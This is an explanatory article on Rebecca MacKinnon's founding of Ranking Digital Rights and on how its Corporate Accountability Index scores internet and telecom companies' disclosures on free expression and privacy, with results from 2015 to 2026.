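# Rebecca MacKinnon, Ranking Digital Rights and the Corporate Accountability Index

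## Why Rebecca MacKinnon founded Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a research project that scores large internet and telecommunications companies on how well they respect their users' rights to free expression and privacy. It bases the scores on what each company publicly discloses about its policies and practices. Rebecca MacKinnon, a former foreign correspondent, founded RDR in 2013 at New America, a think tank in Washington. She launched its first ranking, the Corporate Accountability Index, on 3 November 2015, covering 16 companies. The most recent edition, on telecom companies, appeared in June 2026. The editions are together called the RDR Index, and companies neither apply nor pay to be included.

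### The argument of *Consent of the Networked*

MacKinnon was CNN's bureau chief in Beijing and Tokyo in the late 1990s and early 2000s. From 2004 she worked on free expression and privacy online at several universities and non-profits, according to New America (2020). She co-founded Global Voices, a citizen media network, and became a founding member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a voluntary body in which companies work with civil society groups, investors and academics on free expression and privacy.

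In 2012, while a fellow at New America, MacKinnon published *Consent of the Networked: The Worldwide Struggle for Internet Freedom*. The title plays on "the consent of the governed", the idea that a government's authority is legitimate only if the people it rules have agreed to it. MacKinnon applied that idea to companies. A social network decides which posts stay up, and a phone operator decides how to respond when the police ask for call records or a minister wants a service cut off. Governments used to make most decisions like these, and in a democracy voters and courts can overrule bad ones. Users of a private network have little beyond the terms of service, which they must accept to join. MacKinnon called such companies the "sovereigns of cyberspace", and used the phrase again in the title of her article on the first Index, *Holding the “sovereigns of cyberspace” accountable*.

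Closing an account is easier than emigrating, which weakens the comparison. But leaving is harder than it looks when everyone a person knows uses the same network, or when a country has only two or three phone operators. A user who leaves also cannot take back data that the company has already given to the police.

Ellery Roberts Biddle, a colleague at RDR, wrote in *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon* (2021) that popular writing at the time of the book tended to treat the internet as a "liberation technology", whereas MacKinnon warned about unaccountable companies. Some readers asked what she was going to do about the problem, and the ranking was her answer. Ranking Digital Rights' *Who We Are* calls the book the project's "source code". People cannot hold a company to account for rules they have never seen, and *Who We Are* describes transparency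 as the first step to accountability.

### What the Global Network Initiative left uncovered

By 2012 there was already a standard for every company to meet, but the body that checked companies covered only a few of them.

The standard was the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations approved in 2011. Human rights law had traditionally placed its duties on states. Under the Guiding Principles, a company also has a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever the local government does or fails to do. It should commit to this publicly, study in advance how its products and policies might harm people, and give those people a way to complain and obtain a remedy. But the principles are not a treaty, and they created no inspector to check whether companies follow them.

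In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Google and Yahoo drew harsh criticism for cooperating with the Chinese government's requests for user data, and at least two human rights defenders spent years in prison as a result. *Ranking Digital Rights*, by the project researcher Maréchal (2015), recounts that the three companies formed the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 to work out with activists and technical experts how to handle such demands. Like similar bodies for diamonds and factory labour, the GNI offers companies audits and a confidential place to seek advice. By 2015 it had six member companies, including Facebook.

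A body like the GNI can influence only its members, which are companies that have already accepted the principle. Maréchal gives this as MacKinnon's reason for starting a project that would cover companies whether or not they belonged to the GNI. Biddle adds that the GNI set standards for handling government demands but did not deal with much of what companies do to users for commercial reasons, through their business models and product design. A company could handle police requests properly and still tell its users almost nothing about how it collected and sold their data.

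An outside ranking needs nobody's permission, so it can cover companies that would never join the GNI and commercial practices that no member would have volunteered for review. However, its researchers have to rely on what companies choose to publish, whereas the GNI can offer confidentiality in return for candour. MacKinnon knowingly accepted this limitation. When critics of the first Index objected that it did not examine undisclosed practices, she replied that disclosure was a baseline society should demand, and that investigating what happens inside the "black box" was essential work for others, such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab.

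MacKinnon could follow an existing format, since investors, universities and campaign groups were already ranking companies on carbon emissions, labour practices and minerals from war zones. In *Ranking Digital Rights*, MacKinnon (2014) named two models in particular: the Access to Medicine Index, which ranks drug companies on what they do to get medicines to people in poorer countries, and the Corporate Equality Index, in which the Human Rights Campaign rates American employers on their treatment of gay and transgender staff. She wrote that many such rankings had had "real impact on corporate practices". The project's premise was that a ranking could also change how internet companies behave, but nobody had yet tried this.

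The timing helped MacKinnon's project. Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the United States government had put privacy in the news in 2013. In June 2014 Vodafone published a more extensive account of government surveillance demands than any telecom company had before. Some companies had begun to issue transparency reports with figures on the government demands they received, while others, in MacKinnon's judgement, were doing little more than public relations. Readers had no common measure for telling them apart. Investors had also started to ask about these issues, and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which recommends what American companies should report to shareholders, had added criteria on free expression and privacy.

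### From a workshop to an Index, 2012 to 2015

In the autumn of 2012, MacKinnon began consulting investors, advocates and technologists to find out whether anyone wanted a ranking. A workshop exposed a divide. Participants observed that the usual human rights programmes in corporate responsibility dealt with problems typical of manufacturing and mining, which had little to do with their own work. Many internet privacy groups, meanwhile, had no ties to the corporate responsibility world, Maréchal writes, and some were more comfortable attacking companies than talking to them. To be useful to investors and trusted by activists, a ranking would have to suit both groups.

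There was enough interest to continue, but not much money. In 2013 MacKinnon was the only full-time employee, though she hired Allon Bar on contract late in the year. A partnership with the University of Pennsylvania brought in a little funding for interns and fellows. The university's Annenberg School for Communication hosted the work, and students and staff from business, law and engineering took part. "It was a very shoestring operation," MacKinnon says in Ranking Digital Rights' *In Conversation with RDR Founder Rebecca MacKinnon*. The team could not afford to produce a ranking for the first couple of years, so it spent them on research and consultation.

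In April 2013 a workshop at the university brought together researchers from around the world, technologists, and specialists in human rights and in rankings. The workshop produced a set of draft criteria, which were then just questions that people thought relevant to whether a company was making a genuine effort. Over the summer MacKinnon tested the questions on real companies, working with Tim Libert, Hae-in Lim, some students, and researchers funded by the media-development organisation Internews. The case studies covered the United States, Europe, Brazil, India, China and Russia. The team wanted to learn which criteria it could measure and which made no sense in practice. MacKinnon also wanted the criteria to push companies to improve, and she did not want to produce "sensational reports about outrageous things".

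MacKinnon recalls that several companies found the idea of a public ranking threatening, and that some tried to talk her out of it. Maréchal reports that several company representatives did not at first see what human rights had to do with their business, but became more receptive once the team explained the link and spoke of "user rights" instead. By MacKinnon's account, some of the companies that had objected in 2013 later used the methodology internally. She says she knew the project was succeeding when a company outside the Index asked to be included, and RDR had to refuse because it lacked the resources. MacKinnon is recalling a project she founded, and she does not name the companies.

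RDR developed the questions into a methodology through successive drafts. It published the first in February 2014 and took comments from companies, investors, technologists and human rights specialists. It released a second in late May, kept the consultation open until 7 July, and planned to use a third as the basis for a trial. The consultation slowed the project, but it gave MacKinnon an answer to the charge that the criteria were her own opinions. The companies facing a score had also helped to shape the criteria, which could have made them more lenient. The first results suggest that any such effect was small, since no company scored above 65 percent.

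Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) began its pilot in October 2014 with Sustainalytics, a research firm that assesses companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Sustainalytics was a suitable partner because MacKinnon wanted a standard that made sense to investors and looked like the ratings they already used. The pilot covered 12 publicly traded companies from a range of markets and legal systems. RDR released a report on the pilot in March 2015 but did not publish the companies' scores, because it considered the methodology still experimental and in need of revision.

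The Index that followed in November was much smaller than MacKinnon had planned. In June 2014 she hoped to rank up to 50 internet and telecom companies in 2015 and to add up to 50 makers of devices, software and equipment a year later. The first edition covered eight internet and eight telecom companies, all publicly traded. A lack of money probably explains much of the difference, since she mentions it so often. The team scored each company on 31 indicators, or topics, such as how it handles government demands for user data. MacKinnon presented the result as a diagnostic test and warned that a high score was not an endorsement.

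### Directors, hosts and money since 2015

RDR spent its first decade at New America, and by 2020 its staff had grown to more than a dozen. Foundations provided most of its funding. The Ford Foundation approved $950,000 in May 2016 for RDR to share with New America's Open Technology Institute, and later granted RDR alone $600,000 for the two years from May 2021. In June 2020, RDR listed eight current funders, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Mozilla Foundation and the US State Department's human rights bureau. It takes no money from companies it ranks or might rank, and it said that New America's board and chief executive had never been involved in choosing or scoring them.

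Those rules address corporate influence, but they do less to address a suspicion Maréchal had already encountered in 2015, that accountability and transparency are Western concepts which other countries may set aside in the name of sovereignty. Anyone inclined to that view can easily point to RDR's State Department funding. RDR's best protection is to publish its criteria and the raw research behind each score, so that a company that suspects bias can check for it.

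Jessica Dheere became director in September 2020. She had co-founded SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, and had joined RDR as deputy director about a year earlier. MacKinnon stayed on as founding director until the end of May 2021 and afterwards led public policy advocacy at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia.

On 1 January 2024 RDR left New America for the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that assesses 2,000 large companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals. The move put RDR alongside an existing benchmark of 200 technology companies on digital inclusion, according to the alliance's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America to the World*. RDR was smaller by then. Its *Acknowledgments* for the 2025 edition list a team of five, with help from Open MIC, a research partner whose leadership now included Dheere.

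RDR stayed at the Alliance for a little over two years. On 20 April 2026, *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026) announced that RDR was becoming an independent initiative. According to the post, funding cuts and laws against non-governmental organisations had crippled or dissolved many groups in the field since early 2025, and the survivors felt pressure to accept corporate money. RDR plans to look beyond its usual companies to surveillance, streaming, gaming and financial technology firms, and to start a programme on the makers of generative AI.

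RDR is independent in that it runs itself, but it is not a separate charity. Its fiscal sponsor is Superbloom Design, a California non-profit that lends its charitable status to small projects. According to Superbloom, the sponsor provides the legal and financial infrastructure and keeps fiduciary oversight, while the project's leaders set its direction and answer for its work and budget. Jan Rydzak is RDR's executive director. MacKinnon, now a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has returned as one of four community advisers, who help choose the focus of the work and vouch for its quality.

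The telecom edition of June 2026 was the first research RDR released under the new arrangement. That year, it also announced a "major award" from the settlement of a lawsuit over a data breach.

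## How a company is scored

The Spanish telecom group Telefónica came first in the June 2026 edition, with 57 points out of 100. Researchers had checked its public documents against a list of standards. Ranking Digital Rights' *Missed calls?* put the number of standards for a telecom company at more than 250 in 2022. The final score is simple to calculate. Most of the work, and most of the room for disagreement, is in deciding whether a particular sentence in a company policy meets a particular standard.

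### From the choice of company to the final score

RDR looks for companies that have many users, operate across several regions and provide services that matter to free expression and privacy. RDR's *Methods & Standards* sets no numerical thresholds for these criteria, so the choice depends partly on judgement. Telefónica, which RDR has scored since 2017, clearly meets them, with more than 349 million customers in Europe and Latin America. According to RDR's announcement, the 2025 edition was the first to include privately held companies, X and TikTok's owner ByteDance.

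A group of Telefónica's size publishes more than a small team can read, so RDR examines the parent company, an operating company in its home country and a few consumer services. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telefónica, S.A* lists three services for 2026, all from the Movistar brand in Spain: prepaid mobile, postpaid mobile and fixed-line broadband. For a digital platform such as Google, RDR has examined up to five services. Because RDR looks only at operations in the home market, Telefónica's score reveals little about the terms it offers a customer in Latin America, except where a promise covers the whole group. In 2026, for example, Telefónica lost points because it had dropped a global commitment to net neutrality, the principle that an operator should treat all internet traffic alike.

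RDR tells companies the cut-off date well in advance and keeps copies of the policies in force. For the 2026 edition the date was 31 August 2025, about nine months before publication. A fixed date treats every company equally, but a company can miss out on credit by publishing slightly late. X received no credit in the 2025 edition for a transparency report it published in September 2024, the month after the cut-off, according to RDR's *Score changes since 2022* (2025). The South African operator MTN published its first transparency report in November 2020, two months too late for that year's Index, and did not receive credit for it until 2022, according to RDR's *Who made the biggest gains lost the most ground*.

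Researchers then go through the documents in the language of the home market and record a provisional answer to every question. A second team checks those answers, and RDR's staff settle the disagreements. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* counted 32 outside researchers in 17 countries, so uneven marking is a real risk. Staff therefore compare all the companies on one indicator at a time, so that a vague sentence about employee training earns the same credit whether the company is based in Madrid or Doha. In 2020 they did this once, after the companies had commented, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process*. They now do it both before and after the companies see their draft results.

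Each company can reply to its draft in writing, and many also discuss it with the researchers in a call or meeting. Nine of the 16 companies sent comments in 2015. All but three of the telecom companies did so in 2022, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *ESG investors take note companies are responding to pressure on digital rights*. But RDR changes a score only if the company can point to a public document. In 2015 the French operator Orange told researchers that quality of service guided its network management and that it complied with French law. It had published nothing on the subject, so it scored zero on the network management indicator. Ranking Digital Rights' *2015 Corporate Accountability Index* (2015) printed the explanation and said Orange might earn credit in future by publishing the information. Once staff have dealt with the comments and finished the second comparison, they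 calculate the final scores.

### One indicator from each category

Each indicator consists of several elements, the specific questions that researchers answer. RDR sorts the indicators into three categories.

The governance category covers how a company supervises itself through board oversight, staff training, human rights impact assessments and complaints procedures. Indicator G2, on oversight, has six elements (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020). Researchers check separately whether the board of directors oversees the company's effect on freedom of expression and on privacy, then ask the same two questions about an executive-level committee or officer and about a management-level one. A company that oversees privacy at all three levels but freedom of expression at none would get half marks.

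The freedom of expression category covers rules about content, accounts and advertising, as well as blocking demands and network shutdowns. In Ranking Digital Rights' *2015 Indicators* (2015), indicator F6 dealt with outside requests to restrict content or service. Its eight elements gave credit to a company that:

- explained how it handled government requests made without a court order;
- did the same for court orders;
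- did the same for requests from private parties;
- did the same for requests from foreign jurisdictions;
- gave the legal basis on which it might comply;
- committed to examining requests before deciding;
- committed to resisting unlawful ones;
- offered guidance or examples.

Vodafone was the only company to satisfy all eight elements. AT&T scored 69, equivalent to five and a half, and Orange scored zero. RDR has since split the topic into separate indicators for government and private requests.

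The privacy category covers what data a company collects about its users, how long it keeps the data, who it shares them with and how well it protects them. In 2015, indicator P7 covered data retention. A company received full marks if it disclosed that it kept no user information. Any other company could earn at most 80 percent, with 20 points for each of four elements: keeping the information only in anonymised form, listing the types it kept, stating how long it kept them, and deleting everything after a user closed an account. Vodafone scored 20, the value of one element. Orange followed French retention rules published on a government website, but it scored zero because its own policies neither reproduced nor mentioned them.

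### From answers to a total

Under the current rules, full disclosure on an element earns 100 points and partial disclosure earns 50. An element earns nothing if the researchers find no relevant disclosure, or if what the company has published on the subject does not tell users what they need to know. RDR records these two outcomes separately. It leaves out any element that does not apply to the service.

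Suppose a company receives full credit, partial credit, no credit, partial credit and "not applicable" on the five elements of a hypothetical indicator. The first four earn 100, 50, 0 and 50 points. RDR excludes the fifth, so the score is 200/4 = 50. If RDR counted the inapplicable element as a zero, the score would be 40.

Services count equally, however many customers each has. If the invented company scored 50 on this indicator for prepaid mobile, 50 for postpaid and 20 for broadband, its result would be 40. For the first five governance indicators in 2015, RDR also averaged in the scores of the parent and operating companies, because it expected human rights commitments to start at the top.

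Indicators count equally too, however many elements they contain. Indicator G1, on policy commitments, has three elements, while G4(a), on assessing the effects of government regulation, has eleven. A published promise to respect human rights in the use of algorithms therefore adds nearly four times as much to a company's score as a statement that the company studies how local laws affect its users' privacy, though the promise is surely easier to produce.

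A company's total score is the average of its scores on all the applicable indicators, as Google's 2015 result confirms. Google's 30 indicator scores average 64.9, and its published total was 65. Averaging its three category scores of 78, 68 and 57 would have given 67.7. The total was lower because privacy, its weakest category, had 14 of the 30 indicators.

| Category | Indicators in 2015 | Applied to Google in 2015 | Google's score in 2015 | Indicators since 2020 |
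|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance ("Commitment" in 2015) | 6 | 6 | 78 | 11 |
| Freedom of expression | 11 | 10 | 68 | 24 |
| Privacy | 14 | 14 | 57 | 23 |
| Total | 31 | 30 | 65 | 58 |

According to the 2015 report, each indicator was worth about 3.3 percent of the total for an internet company and 3.6 percent for a telecom company, to which only 28 indicators applied. *Methods & Standards* still describes the total as an average across all indicators. Telefónica's 2026 figures are consistent with this, since its total is 57, while its category scores of 80, 39 and 60 average 59.7.

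In 2015 the choice of scoring rule did not affect the order of the companies, but now it can change a company's rank considerably. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* places ByteDance seventh among ten leading companies, with a total of 43. The company scored 54 on freedom of expression, 46 on privacy and only 11 on governance, which counts for roughly a fifth of the total. If the three categories had equal weight, ByteDance would score 37 and come last of the ten. Readers who think internal oversight deserves a third of the marks can recalculate the totals from the published figures. Ranking Digital Rights' *Collecting your data* also offers ready-made spreadsheets to researchers who want to score other companies.

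### How the criteria changed

The 2014 pilot used graded answers such as "strong", "partial" and "weak". For the first Index in 2015, RDR scored most of the 31 indicators with a checklist of elements, but several had their own formats. The retention indicator was capped at 80 percent. For encryption, researchers chose one answer from a descending scale, and a service earned full marks if it encrypted private content by default and the company itself could not access it. By 2020 RDR was applying the same scale of full, partial or no credit to every element, which makes a score easier to reconstruct.

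RDR overhauled its method for the 2017 Index after reviewing the raw data from the first Index in detail and consulting companies, investors, academics and civil society groups. It expanded the ranking from 16 to 22 companies and added what it called mobile ecosystems: Apple's iOS, Google's Android and Samsung's version of Android. A company that controls a phone's operating system can affect the owner's rights as much as a social network can, and the 2015 criteria had not covered these systems. RDR kept the 2017 method for the 2018 edition. In 2019 it strengthened the indicator on complaints and remedies, and added basic questions to the governance category about the risks of algorithms and targeted advertising. The 2019 Index had 35 indicators.

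Those additions were a first step towards a much larger revision that RDR had begun in January 2019. Its staff had concluded that the existing criteria did not cover the algorithms that select what people see or the advertising that companies target at them using their data, both of which underlie the platforms' business model. RDR published draft indicators in October 2019 after hearing from more than 90 experts, tested them on companies, and reported the results in March 2020. It published the final version in June. Companies had already seen the drafts, but they had only about three months between the final version and the September cut-off.

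The index now had 58 indicators. RDR looked for published rules on how advertisers may target users, evidence that companies enforce those rules, and policies on how companies develop and use algorithms. It also expected companies to assess the risk of discrimination, for example when an advertiser shows different offers to people of different ethnic groups or ages. Amazon and Alibaba joined the ranking that year, so RDR adapted its questions to online shops and voice assistants. Most companies' totals fell, so comparing raw scores between the 2019 and 2020 editions is misleading.

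RDR has kept the same 58 indicators since 2020. The 2022 edition used the same indicators and research method as the 2020 edition (Ranking Digital Rights, *How did digital platforms scores change since last year?*, 2022), and so did the 2025 edition. The wording is therefore older than most generative AI products. The AI findings in Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) include whether telecom companies let users keep their information from being used to develop algorithms, which the 2020 criteria already covered.

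RDR's marking can change between editions even when the criteria stay the same. Telefónica's total was 57 in both 2022 and 2026, although RDR judged that its disclosure had become worse. Staff had re-evaluated several elements, and the adjustments happened to offset the decline. To measure change between editions, RDR compares the answers to questions that appeared in both and corrects for differences in marking. The corrected figures are a better guide to change than the difference between two published totals.

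### Disclosure and conduct

Critics of the first Index pointed out that a company can publish an admirable policy and ignore it, or behave well and publish nothing. The scores contain clear examples of this problem. By 2015, mobile customers in Britain had documented the notices that Vodafone displayed when they tried to open a blocked page, and RDR's researchers knew about them. But Vodafone had publicly committed to showing notices only for pages blocked at the request of the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection group, and it scored 17 out of 100 on notifying users. Google lost credit in 2022 partly because it had described the encryption of Gmail and Google Drive in a blog post that RDR by then considered out of date. RDR did not report any change in the encryption.

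MacKinnon left others to check companies' conduct, and Ranking Digital Rights called disclosure "a powerful starting point" for them in its answers to common questions about the first Index. This is a good reply where outsiders can run the check. A subscriber can visit a blocked page and see whether a notice appears, and a user can request a copy of their data and see what arrives. Without a published promise, they would have nothing to hold the company to.

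The reply is weaker for governance, because outsiders cannot watch a board meeting or sit in on staff training. RDR also does not expect companies to publish the detailed results of their human rights impact assessments, since these may contain sensitive information. It gives credit to a company that has an outside body vet its assessments, and further credit if that body holds a recognised human rights accreditation. Telefónica's governance score fell in 2026 partly because it no longer named a credible human rights organisation in that role. But outside vetting accounts for only two of the eleven elements in G4(a), so a company could score 82 on that indicator with no external check. Telefónica's best category score, 80 for governance, is also the one readers can least easily verify.

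### National law

Some companies would break the law by publishing what RDR wants to see. RDR says it scores what a company does or fails to do "regardless of the reason", and it discusses legal obstacles in the written report on each company instead. It also encourages companies to lobby for better laws. Companies also get credit for doing what the law requires. Bharti Airtel had the highest score for remedy in 2015, largely because India, its home country, required a complaints procedure.

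Orange's 2015 result gives a sense of how much the law can lower a company's score. French law prevented Orange from telling users about government surveillance, from publishing information about surveillance requests and, in many cases, from identifying the web pages it had blocked. These restrictions affected three indicators. If RDR had given Orange full marks on all three, which is more than the law could justify, its total would have risen from 37 to about 46, still behind AT&T at 50 and Vodafone at 54. French law did not stop Orange from explaining how it handled requests from private parties, or from making its privacy policy available to people who were not customers.

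Vodafone faced similar restrictions in Britain and handled them better. It published a country-by-country account of what it could not disclose, citing the relevant laws, and RDR gave it credit for this. Many companies under a gag order can do the same, provided the law itself is not secret.

If RDR had instead treated forbidden disclosures as not applicable, they would have dropped out of the average, and a government could have raised its companies' scores by banning more disclosure. Users would also have lost a warning about missing information, and they are equally uninformed whether the company chose to withhold it or the state required it to. The unadjusted total is less useful to an investor judging a company's managers, though, because it doesn't separate their choices from legal limits, a problem that is worse in countries with much harsher laws than France. RDR replied in 2015 that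 even companies in the bottom half of the ranking could improve on many indicators without any change in the law.

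## What the scores show from 2015 to 2026

No company has scored more than 65 out of 100 in any edition of the RDR Index. Google scored 65 in 2015 and again in 2017, and every leader since has scored lower. Most of that apparent decline comes from RDR making its criteria harder to meet. The criteria have stayed the same since 2020, and in that time companies near the bottom have improved slowly while the American leaders' scores have hardly changed. The large exception is X, formerly Twitter, which led the platforms in 2022 and then withdrew much of what it had published.

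### The first results

In the 2015 Index, six of the 16 companies scored at least 50, and seven scored 22 or less. Nine reached 30, which Ranking Digital Rights treated as the minimum for a meaningful effort to respect users' rights.

| Company | Total | Commitment | Freedom of expression | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet** | | | | |
| Google | 65 | 78 | 68 | 57 |
| Yahoo | 58 | 80 | 53 | 52 |
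| Microsoft | 56 | 82 | 46 | 53 |
| Twitter | 50 | 35 | 58 | 51 |
| Kakao (South Korea) | 47 | 39 | 59 | 42 |
| Facebook | 41 | 62 | 35 | 36 |
| Tencent (China) | 16 | 8 | 19 | 17 |
| Mail.Ru (Russia) | 13 | 2 | 23 | 11 |
| **Telecom** | | | | |
| Vodafone (UK) | 54 | 75 | 47 | 49 |
| AT&T (US) | 50 | 57 | 42 | 52 |
| Orange (France) | 37 | 73 | 29 | 24 |
| América Móvil (Mexico) | 22 | 11 | 27 | 25 |
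| MTN (South Africa) | 18 | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| Bharti Airtel (India) | 17 | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| Axiata (Malaysia) | 16 | 0 | 23 | 17 |
| Etisalat (UAE) | 14 | 3 | 21 | 14 |

The companies differed most on Commitment, the category RDR later renamed governance. Seven had published concrete measures such as staff training, whistleblowing channels or impact assessments, and all seven belonged to the GNI or to the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, an industry group with similar aims. The seven best Commitment scores ranged from AT&T's 57 to Microsoft's 82, and the next company, Kakao, had 39. But a company with good internal procedures did not necessarily tell its users more. Kakao and Twitter scored more than ten points higher than Microsoft on freedom of expression, although Microsoft's Commitment score was more than twice theirs.

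Nine of the 16 companies published some figures on outside requests to remove content, close accounts or hand over user data. None published anything about the actions it had taken to enforce its own terms of service, such as how often it had removed posts. MacKinnon said at the launch that there were "no winners". Ranking Digital Rights (2015) found significant deficiencies even at Google and Vodafone, which scored highest in their industries.

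### The editions that followed

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Top platform | Top telecom company | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | 31 | Google | Vodafone | First edition |
| 2017 | 22 | 35 | Google | AT&T and Vodafone | New method; mobile ecosystems added |
| 2018 | 22 | 35 | Google | Vodafone | Most companies improved |
| 2019 | 24 | 35 | Microsoft | Telefónica | Microsoft passed Google |
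| 2020 | 26 | 58 | Twitter | Telefónica | New indicators lowered most totals |
| 2022 | 14 platforms, 12 telecom companies | 58 | Twitter | Telefónica | Two separate scorecards |
| 2025 | 14 platforms | 58 | Microsoft | – | X fell to seventh |
| 2026 | 12 telecom companies | 58 | – | Telefónica | MTN and América Móvil entered the top three |

The larger field of companies in 2017 widened the range of scores. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *2017 corporate accountability index evaluates 22 companies on their commitments* gives Google 65 and the Qatari operator Ooredoo 5. AT&T and Vodafone, the highest-scoring telecom companies, had 48 each. A year later Google and Microsoft slipped slightly while most others gained, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Companies Have More Work to Do on Privacy, Freedom of Expression*.

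By 2019 many companies had a formal human rights policy, but far fewer had disclosed how they carried it out. Only a third earned credit on the indicators for senior oversight and for staff training and whistleblowing, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights 2019 index finds tech companies 'still failing'*. Telefónica ranked first among telecom companies that year and has remained first since. Its total score rose from 49 in 2020 to 57 in 2022. Ranking Digital Rights (2023) attributed the rise largely to broader assessments of human rights risks and to new disclosures.

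### Raw totals and real change

Google's score of 65 in 2015 and Alphabet's 49 in 2025 are not directly comparable, because the first is based on 31 indicators and the second on 58, including questions on algorithms and targeted advertising that RDR did not ask in 2015. Ndiwalana recounts in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that when RDR introduced those questions in 2020, most companies disclosed almost nothing about how they used algorithms, and even fewer explained how they developed them.

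Suppose a company averages 60 on 35 indicators, and RDR then adds 23 more on which it averages 10. Its total score falls from 60 to about 40, or (35 × 60 + 23 × 10)/58, even though its policies haven't changed. The actual revision was more complicated, since RDR also split and reworded older indicators.

The totals in Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025) show the break between 2019 and 2020:

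| Platform | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 62 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 61 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| Meta (Facebook) | 57 | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| Apple | 46 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
| Kakao | 50 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | – | – | – | 43 |
| X (Twitter) | 55 | 53 | 56 | 40 |
| Yandex | 32 | 27 | 35 | 37 |
| Alibaba | – | 25 | 26 | 33 |
| Baidu | 23 | 25 | 28 | 33 |
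| Tencent | 26 | 22 | 25 | 30 |
| Samsung | 29 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| Amazon | – | 20 | 25 | 27 |
| VK (Mail.Ru) | 21 | 27 | 28 | 27 |

Nine of the 11 platforms scored in both 2019 and 2020 lost points. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each lost 12 or 13, while Baidu and VK gained. The revision also moved Twitter from fourth to first among these 11. Its score fell, but its rivals lost far more.

To measure real change between two editions, Ranking Digital Rights compares only the questions that appeared in both, and re-scores earlier answers where its marking has since changed. Kakao and Apple both scored 44 in 2022 and 2025, but on this comparison Kakao gained 1.02 points and Apple lost 0.27. X's raw total fell by 16 points and its adjusted score by 14.62. Rounding in the published totals accounts for part of the difference between raw and adjusted changes.

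If a company drops from full to partial credit on one element of a four-element indicator for all its services, its total falls by about 0.2 points. Apple's decline could therefore come from little more than a single changed answer. The comparison also covers only two editions at a time, so it does not produce a continuous series back to 2015.

Raw totals since 2020 are a fair guide to larger changes, because the indicators have stayed the same. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft each changed by two points or less between 2020 and 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent gained eight points each, and Yandex gained ten. Excluding X, the average of the 12 platforms scored in both years rose from 33 to 37. At that rate, the average would take about 15 more years to reach 50.

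### Platforms in 2025

Microsoft came first in the 2025 edition with 50 points, the same as in 2022, followed by Alphabet with 49 and Meta with 47. Ten of the 13 platforms with an earlier score improved on the adjusted comparison, though Meta gained only 0.9. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) reported two declines in its press release *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). This matches the raw totals for X and VK, but the adjusted comparison also shows a decline for Apple. RDR also stated in the release that, for the third time in a row, no company had scored above 50. This is wrong, since Twitter scored 53 in 2020 and 56 in 2022, but the claim is true for the narrower group of indicators on targeted advertising.

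Alibaba improved most, with its governance score rising by 21 points, compared with nearly 15 for Tencent and 11 for Baidu, according to Zhang (2025), in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency*. Alibaba and Tencent made their first human rights commitments, and all three companies disclosed more about how senior managers supervise human rights issues. Alibaba's governance score was still only 29. In its 2025 summary, Ranking Digital Rights credited all three with regularly assessing how government rules affect both free expression and privacy. But Ranking Digital Rights' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited* found that Alibaba's new measures protected privacy and did not address free expression.

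The Chinese companies remained far less open about government demands. On the indicators covering these demands, Alibaba scored 16, Baidu 13 and Tencent 12, against 72 for Apple. Alibaba now discloses that it has board-level oversight of compliance, but it publishes no figures on how much content the authorities ask it to restrict.

Some changes elsewhere gave users direct protection. Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, so the company cannot read the messages. Samsung promised to notify users of data breaches without delay. Google published its first policy on how it develops algorithms, although Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* (2025) describes the company's overall performance as largely stagnant.

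Averages by topic show more clearly where platforms disclose little. The 14 platforms averaged 61 on security and 41 on government demands, but only 32 on targeted advertising, 21 on algorithms and 10 on private requests for content removal or user data. Seven published no figures on government demands for user data. Eleven disclosed nothing about advertisements they had removed for breaking their content rules and showed no evidence of enforcing their targeting rules.

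Ndiwalana found that fewer than half the companies assessed the human rights effects of their algorithms, as in 2020 and 2022. TikTok was the only one of ten social media services to state clearly that it uses people's data to develop its algorithms by default. Most companies did not disclose whether users had a choice about this, but Ndiwalana reports that Amazon and Apple let people control how the companies' voice assistants use such data. RDR's press release was therefore too broad in saying that companies were training AI models on users' data with no way to opt out.

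### The fall of X

Twitter's 2022 score of 56 was based on policies in force on 1 November 2021, almost six months before the company accepted Elon Musk's takeover bid. Twitter led the ranking because it had stronger content policies than its competitors and published relatively detailed figures on moderation, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Twitter, Inc*. But it provided no evidence that it assessed how government regulation, its own rule enforcement or its targeted advertising affected human rights.

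In 2025, X scored 40 points and ranked seventh. Its adjusted loss of 14.62 points is the largest in the history of the RDR Index. The next-largest decline that year was VK's, at 2.08 points. Ranking Digital Rights found that X had stopped disclosing who inside the company oversees human rights and how it consults outside groups. The platform still committed to respecting human rights, but its parent company did not. X also disclosed less about how it restricts content under its own rules and in response to outside requests.

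X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. A short blog post in April 2023 gave a reduced overview of content restrictions for the first half of 2022, and Ranking Digital Rights says X also took down many of the reports that Twitter had published since 2011. X published a report in September 2024, but it missed the cut-off, so X was somewhat more open than its score implied when the results appeared in April 2025. The report might have restored some marks for figures on content and government requests, but it could not have made up for the missing information about oversight.

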